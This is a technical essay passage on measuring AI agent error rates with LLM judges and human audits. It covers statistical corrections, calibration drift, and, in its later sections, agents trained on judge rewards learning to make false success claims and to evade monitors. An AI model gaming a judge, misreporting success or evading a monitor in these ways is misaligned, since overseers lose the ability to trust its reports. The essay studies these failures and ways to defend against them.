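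Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge each other's multiple-choice answers. On text questions, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and on questions with images it did so in none. In the best pairing, with GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels used without a judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but each human label was worth only 0.25 labels used without a judge.

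These figures understate how much judges help, because Choi and colleagues used a Rogan–Gladen correction. With unlimited verdicts and random audits, that method makes each audit worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²) audits used alone, exactly one fewer than with PPI++. It therefore beats the audits alone only if ρ² is above 0.5, and the halving limit rules that out for any judge no better than the agent. With PPI++, each audit could have been worth up to 2.45 audits used alone in the best pairing, and up to 1.25 when Sonnet judged GPT-5.5.

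The same reservation applies to the results of Lee and colleagues. They found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but that GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another collection of such comparisons.

PPI++ may not have saved any labels on Chatbot Arena either. Chen and colleagues took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons and used 10% of the votes in each as labels. Their 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. They don't give a width for the labels alone, but the usual formula gives 0.23 to 0.26 for 41 to 49 votes that are nearly evenly split.

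In *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, verdicts from GPT-4o-mini added little to 200 human labels because the judge accepted too many failures. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) studied panels of judges and found that, with at least 30 labelled cases, calibrating all the judges together generally gave better probability estimates than keeping only the most accurate ones. The exceptions included judges that were reliably worse than chance or mostly gave unreadable answers. The study did not measure how many labels this saved.

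### Which claims to audit

Auditing only the claims that the judge flags misses the false claims that it passes. Flagged claims are an appealing target because 40% of them are false in the example, compared with 4.7% of passed claims. An operator who checked all 150 flagged claims would find 60 false ones and might report a rate of 6%. But 40 of the 850 passed claims are also false, so the true rate is 10%.

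An operator therefore has to audit both groups and weight each group's rate of false claims by its share of all claims. If the operator audits 100 flagged claims and 100 passed ones, about 40 of the flagged claims and 5 of the passed ones would be false. Pooling the two samples would give a rate of about 22%. Weighting them gives 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7%, or 10%.

For a fixed number of audits, the estimate is most precise when each group's share is proportional to its size times its standard deviation. This product is 0.15 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.073, for flagged claims and 0.85 × √(0.047 × 0.953), or 0.180, for passed claims. Of 200 audits, 58 should go to flagged claims and 142 to passed ones. Passed claims get more audits, even though fewer of them are false, because the group is so much larger. If all 200 audited claims come from the 1,000 judged claims, the standard error is about 1.8 points,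 compared with 2.0 for random audits and PPI++.

Calculating this split requires rates that the operator doesn't know yet. Choi and colleagues start with ten audits in each group, estimate the rates, and then allocate the rest. In the example, ten passed claims have a 62% chance of including no false ones. That would give an estimated error rate of zero, which would suggest that the group needs no more audits. Choi and colleagues avoid estimates of zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each group's count.

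Answers can also be grouped more simply, by the model's own stated confidence. GPT-5.5 was overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but grouping only requires that less confident answers be wrong more often, and they were. With 200 audits divided among the groups in proportion to their size, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for simple random sampling. Dividing the audits equally raised the error to 4.56 points because small groups received too many of them. Proportional grouping by confidence therefore made 200 audits as precise as about 255 randomly sampled ones. This is a slightly larger gain than the example judge can provide, and it requires no judge.

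More complex selection rules can also work, such as auditing a larger share of the claims on which two judges disagree. Every claim must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and each audited claim must be weighted in inverse proportion to that chance.

### Dividing a budget between judging and auditing

Suppose the variance of an estimate is A/n + B/m, for n judged claims and m audits. One more dollar of judging reduces it by A/(n² × judge cost), and one more dollar of auditing reduces it by B/(m² × audit cost). At the best split the two reductions are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Rearranging gives

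m/n = √[(B × judge cost) / (A × audit cost)].

If the operator audits the flagged and passed groups in proportion to their sizes, A is the variance between the two groups and B is the variance within them. In the example, the total variance of 0.09 splits into 0.016 between groups and 0.074 within them. If a verdict costs 5 cents and an audit costs $5, the best ratio of audits to verdicts is √[(0.074 × 0.05)/(0.016 × 5)], or about 0.22, which is roughly one audit for every five judged claims. A budget of $1,000 pays for about 885 verdicts and 191 audits, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 points if the whole budget is spent on 200 audits.

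A judge is worth paying for only if an audit costs more than ρ²/(1 − √(1 − ρ²))² times as much as a verdict. Above that threshold, the best split of the budget between verdicts and audits does better than spending it all on audits. For the example judge, an audit has to cost at least 21 times as much as a verdict. In *PaperBench*, an expert's grading cost about 18 times as much as the judge's, so a judge with the example's error rates would not have been worth paying for there. With FaithDetector's error rates, the threshold is only about three times.

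Choi and colleagues make a similar calculation for the six pairings in which their correction saved labels. The judge saved money only if a human label cost more than 9 cents in the best pairing and more than $21.55 in the worst.

### Mistakes in the audits

All these corrections treat the audits as correct. Suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. If 10% of claims are false, the reviewers will reject 13.5% of all claims (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9). More audits by the same reviewers would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 13.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true rate, (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 10%, but someone has to measure the reviewers' error rates by checking a sample of their decisions more carefully.

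Faulty audits also distort what an operator learns about the judge. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, the example judge will appear to catch 43% of false claims instead of its true 60%, because a third of the claims that reviewers call false are true. If reviewers and judge tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will look better than it is, and the audits can't reveal the mistakes they share.

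Browserbase annotators changed some of their labels after reading the Universal Verifier's verdicts. In the one run with published counts from before and after, the changes raised the judge's ρ² from 0.18 to 0.40. Combining 200 audits with the judge's verdicts therefore gives at most the precision of 243 audits alone if the earlier labels are right, or 334 if the later ones are. Reviewers who audit claims for calibration should decide on their labels before they see the judge's verdict.

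A few wrong labels can change which judge looks better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the probabilities from Jev, the judge that writes no text, with those from a language model on 240 items. Jev scored better on three measures of probability quality, but worse on all three after people corrected 28 of the labels. The researchers had chosen which items to re-examine, so 28 in 240 isn't an estimate of how often such labels are wrong.

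### Decisions about single claims

Correcting the average doesn't change any individual verdict. After the correction, an operator knows that about 10% of claims are false, but a flagged claim is still more likely to be true than false. In the study by Lyu and Thompson, calibration removed nearly all of the judges' average error, yet the calibrated scores predicted individual ratings poorly. A constant calculated from the worker ratings estimated the overall acceptance rate about as well as a calibrated judge did.

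A judge can also reject too much good work. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge of proposed code merges on 292 cases that people had labelled. The judge accepted none of the bad merges but only 64.6% of the good ones. On cases like these, an operator could trust each acceptance, but the acceptance rate would understate how many merges were good. Trusting acceptances still requires care, because a related judge accepted two of the four bad merges in part of a separate sample.

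Some methods guarantee a limit on one kind of mistake. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits the false alarm rate of a judge that scores an agent's work after every step. The method uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. It flags a run as soon as this ratio passes a threshold.

To set the threshold, the method records the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached, then picks a value that few successful runs should exceed. It uses the highest ratio because a judge that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues use, an overall false-alarm limit of 5% requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method never flags anything. It also needs other runs to learn the ratio, and Sadhuka and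 colleagues found that a few hundred runs in total worked well.

The tests of the method covered mathematics and question answering, not claims about the state of a system. On one set of questions, with the limit at 40%, the method flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying the same 40% setting directly to the judge's scores flagged 84% of failed runs but also 60% of successful ones.

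This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the judge misses, and a judge with uninformative scores would miss most of them. It also doesn't make individual flags reliable. Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, 43% of the example judge's flags would be wrong.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that the same method can instead limit missed failures if it is calibrated on failed runs. A 5% limit requires at least 116 claims that audits have shown to be false. If 10% of claims are false, finding 116 takes about 1,160 random audits. Auditing only flagged claims would take fewer audits, but it would find only false claims that the judge has already caught.

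## Whether a calibration survives a change in the agent

A judge's error rates depend on whose claims it reads, so rates that an operator estimated from 200 audits of one agent may not hold for the next version. Weak agents often contradict themselves in obvious ways, and stronger agents do so less. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that more capable question-answering models made fewer surface-level errors and that judges rejected a smaller share of their wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in the automated graders used for training, cites a case in which the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger.

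A drop like this can make a worse agent look like an improvement. Suppose 10% of the old agent's claims were false and the judge caught 60% of them, as in the 1,000-claim example. The new agent makes false claims twice as often, but they are harder to spot, and the judge catches only 30%. The judge still flags 10% of true claims, so it flags 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 14% of all claims, compared with 15% before. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives an estimate of (0.14 − 0.1)/0.5, or 8%, down from 10%, even though the true rate has risen to 20%.

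### One calibration for all agents or one for each

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs no audits of a new agent, whereas PPI++ normally does, so users may be inclined to calibrate only once. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the effect of sharing one calibration between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, two other models judged the answers, and the answer key was used to determine which were correct. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

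| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting with a shared calibration made the estimate worse. It put Gemma well behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded the true value. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

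Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies any difference in how the judge treats two agents. Suppose two agents each make false claims 10% of the time, and the example judge flags 10% of one agent's true claims and 13% of the other's. It then flags 15% and 17.7% of their claims overall. Dividing the 2.7-point gap by 0.5 doubles it, so the second agent appears to make false claims 15.4% of the time.

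Using PPI++ instead of Rogan–Gladen doesn't help. Fiedler shows that when audits of one agent are used to correct the judge's verdicts on another, PPI++ is unbiased only if its weight λ is 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen.

With separate calibrations, PPI++ at least put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead by about nine or ten points. Doubling the calibration labels narrowed the intervals but barely changed the estimates. Random audits of each model shouldn't produce a consistent bias, so the calibration questions may have happened to suit Gemma.

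Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. A large difference is a good reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. The check also requires audits of both agents, which sharing was meant to avoid. An operator who has those audits can use them in PPI++ instead.

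### Testing an old calibration on a small fresh sample

As a compromise, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose in *Causal Judge Evaluation* to keep the old calibration but test it on every new policy before relying on it. Their method has three steps.

1. Collect judge scores and a small number of reference labels for one policy. Fit a curve that predicts the label from the score and never falls as the score rises. A more flexible version also uses the length of the response, because judges often favour long ones.
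2. Run the judge on a new policy's responses, convert each score to a predicted label, and average the predictions.
3. Obtain reference labels for about 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and subtract the prediction from each. These differences are the residuals. If their average is further from zero than chance would explain, the old calibration has failed for this policy, and the operator should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score.

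Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies. The original was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels.

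The calibration passed the test for three of the four new policies and failed for the deliberately unhelpful one. The calibrated judge greatly overrated that policy's answers (the average residual was −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1), but still ranked it below the others.

With reference labels for 5% of the original policy's responses, the method ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything ($4.05 against $55). Averaged over all the sample sizes and label shares tested, it ordered 94% correctly. The saving for a single policy was 8.8-fold. These figures exclude the cost of the test itself. Two hundred labels for each of the four new policies would add about $1.76, reducing the 14-fold saving to about 9.5-fold. Labelling everything is also an expensive baseline. The same $4.05 would buy about 368 GPT-5 labels for each policy, and those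 alone might order the policies quite well.

All of this concerns chat responses, and the reference was another model's opinion. The method has not been shown to work as well for claims about refunds or backups, where the reference would be the state of the system. The nearest evidence is a smaller experiment in which unit tests graded short programs. When at least 10% of the programs had reference labels, calibration reduced the error by 32 to 84% for policies that passed the residual test. But when GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the calibration failed the test, with an average residual of −0.065.

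The test is less sensitive for false claims because they are rare. In the 1,000-claim example, 40% of flagged claims and 4.7% of passed ones are false, so a calibrated judge would predict those rates. With 100 audits of an unchanged agent, the average residual has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Chance alone can then produce an average more than five points from zero, so the test would usually miss a rise of two or three points in the rate of false claims. The average residual is about 10 points for the agent whose false claims doubled while the judge's sensitivity halved, and the test would detect that change about three times in four with 100 audits.

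A zero average also doesn't show that the judge errs as it did before. Landesberg and Narayan point out that extra misses in one kind of task can offset extra false alarms in another. The overall rate would then be right even though individual verdicts had become less reliable.

Like PPI with old audits, Landesberg and Narayan's calibration goes wrong when the share of false claims changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. They measured this in comparisons of two responses. When wins made up 30% of the calibration set but 51% of the test set, their method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen was off by less than one. When both sets had the same share of wins, their method was more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

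### A judge tuned on too few examples

Calibration can also fail when the agent stays the same, if someone has adjusted the judge to fit the cases used to measure it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a code-review judge that rated the quality of software repositories from 1 to 5. Its developers revised its instructions until it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of a set of 15 repositories. With the same instructions, it matched exactly on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

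The full set appears to include the original 15. If so, the judge matched 12 of those but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Senior engineers scored the original 15, while a language model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39, so some of the drop may reflect that model's scoring mistakes.

Further tuning on all 54 repositories did little. Over six rounds of changes to the instructions, the number of exact matches ranged from 23 to 28. In the best round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score. That version had three more exact matches than the starting version, too few to be good evidence of an improvement.

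The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures on the transcripts its makers used to develop it than on a separate set. An operator should measure error rates on audits that nobody has used to adjust the judge, and should measure them again on new audits after each round of changes.

### When false claims pay

Training an agent on a judge's verdicts is more likely to invalidate a calibration than replacing the agent is, because the agent changes in response to the judge. The practice is common enough that *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats language-model judges as one of three main kinds of reward for agents that operate graphical interfaces, alongside fixed rules and learned scoring models.

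Suppose an agent has failed at a task. It can admit this and get a reward of 0, or it can claim success. The judge passes a false claim with probability a, and a passed claim gets a reward of 1. The expected reward for a false claim is therefore a, so training favours it over the honest report whenever a is above zero.

Audits with a penalty can reverse this. If a random share q of claims goes to an expensive check instead of the judge, and a false claim caught there costs L, a false claim earns

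(1 − q) × a − q × L

on average. This is negative when q is greater than a/(a + L). The table gives the share of claims that the operator has to audit before false claims stop paying.

| False acceptance rate, a | Penalty L = 1 | Penalty L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the expensive check is always right, that the agent can't tell which claims will go to it, that training responds to the average reward, and that honest failure reports earn zero. If they earned h instead, the required share would fall to (a − h)/(a + L). With a = 0.4, L = 1 and h = 0.2, it would be 14% instead of 29%. But the agent would have less incentive to finish the task, because success would earn only 0.8 more than an honestly reported failure.

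The least realistic assumption is that a stays fixed. An operator who measures a = 0.4 before training and audits 30% of claims makes false claims only narrowly unprofitable. If the agent learns to make false claims that pass 90% of the time, they become profitable again. It is safer to plan for a judge that passes everything. With a = 1, the required share is 1/(1 + L), so a penalty of 4 and audits of just over 20% of claims would be enough however far the judge deteriorates.

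The operator can do fewer audits by checking only claims that the judge has passed, since flagged claims earn nothing. It must again audit a share 1/(1 + L) of the passed claims, whatever the value of a. These audits would no longer reveal the judge's false alarms.

In theory, a very large penalty makes a very low audit rate sufficient. With a = 0.4 and L = 40, auditing 1% of claims is enough. But a training step with 256 attempts would then include only two or three audits, and in many steps they would catch no false claims. An audit that wrongly judged a true claim false would also penalize the agent by 40.

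Two graders of the same work can have very different false acceptance rates. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs in a simulated smartphone. One, a language-model judge, passed 83% of the successes, but only 53% of the runs it passed were successes. These figures and its 72% agreement with the labels imply that it passed about a third of the failures, which would require auditing about 25% of claims at L = 1. The other grader checks every action that changes the phone's state against a reference list and uses a model only where wording can vary. It passed well under 1% of the failures, which would require auditing less than 1% of claims at the same L. Both rates come from a fixed set of runs and could change once an agent trains on either grader's verdicts.

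### Random errors and errors an agent can learn

Training can still work when the judge makes many random mistakes. Current methods often compare several attempts at the same task, so they depend on how much higher true claims score than false ones on average. For the example judge, this difference is J, or 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with random errors and predicts that a policy learns as long as J is positive, stops learning when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

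Experiments mostly agree. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and 76% after training with all rewards correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and found that the best result stayed within two points of error-free training when rewards were reversed for up to 15% of groups of attempts. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered results by three to five points. One exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

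In these experiments, the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so the policy can't learn to cause one. A real judge's errors often follow a pattern, such as passing most false claims that include an invented confirmation number, and training makes those claims more common. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* explicitly excludes such persistent blind spots from its controlled tests.

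In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of checker error by planting faults in a checker for arithmetic problems and tracking the policy's true accuracy throughout training. With a correct checker, accuracy rose to about 86%. Random errors slowed progress but left the final accuracy much the same. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. Consistently accepting certain wrong answers did lasting damage, with accuracy levelling off at about 64% under one planted fault and falling to almost zero under another.

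Both of those faults made the checker accept any answer with a certain feature. The outcome depended largely on how common the feature was before training and whether answers with it tended to be right. When a common feature went with correct work, the policy adopted it and kept most of its skill. When it went with poor work, the policy learned the poor work too. Rare features that went with poor work usually disappeared.

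The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage it caused. One version accepted wrong answers close to the correct value, whether too high or too low. Another accepted them only when they were off in one direction. This second version made fewer mistakes at the start, so an audit before training would have favoured it, but it led to worse results.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker accepted and combined it with correct work. The correct checker gave wrong answers zero reward but no penalty, which corresponds to L = 0 in the calculation above. Without a penalty, even frequent audits give the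 policy no reason to drop the feature.

Real judges have drifted away from true success as well. Among the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review:

- Five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed when a language-model judge supplied the reward.
- With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend.
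- Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, and judges with 92% or more improved it.
- Unit tests that let some wrong programs through raised the training score by 8.4 points and the score on separate tests by 0.2.

The unit tests did not measurably harm the policy, but the training score alone gave a false impression of progress.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized models, mostly on mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found none that measured the effect of grading errors while training agents on long tasks. The mechanism should also apply to claims about refunds and deployments, but nobody has measured how quickly a judge's false acceptance rate would rise for such claims.

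### Penalties from a second monitor

A developer can add a monitor that reduces the reward when it detects unwanted behaviour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding, medical chat and writing biographies. Each setting had a known loophole that let the model earn reward without doing good work. The monitor was either a language-model judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the Qwen model's internal activity.

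In the coding setting, the policy still learned to exploit the loophole in most runs with a simple penalty. Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The real monitors' errors followed patterns that the policy learned.

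Four language-model judges were about equally accurate before the policy was trained, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training and left the policy with better coding skills. A test on old transcripts would not have shown that the more expensive judge was worth paying for. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped one model and hurt another.

Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed the exploit more, but they also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. In the most severe settings, some runs ended with a policy that gave almost no correct answers.

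Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easy set learned the exploit, compared with all runs on the hard set. This fits the comparison of average rewards, because a policy that can often solve a problem gives up more reward by cheating. Wong and colleagues estimate that, under a 90%-accurate simulated monitor, exploiting the loophole earned an average of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

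In the other two settings, they then combined a more capable judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems. In medical chat, the unwanted behaviour fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biography writing, the improved judge fully suppressed it, while the best version of the probe reduced it by only nine percentage points. All three loopholes were known in advance, which makes a monitor much easier to design and test.

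Replacing the judge after training doesn't provide an independent check. In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same outputs. Agreement among several judges at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the agent's claims are true.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. Noticing a large change doesn't take many audits. If the false acceptance rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, the judge will pass about nine of the next ten false claims that audits uncover, instead of about four. When 10% of claims are false, finding ten false ones takes about 100 random audits.
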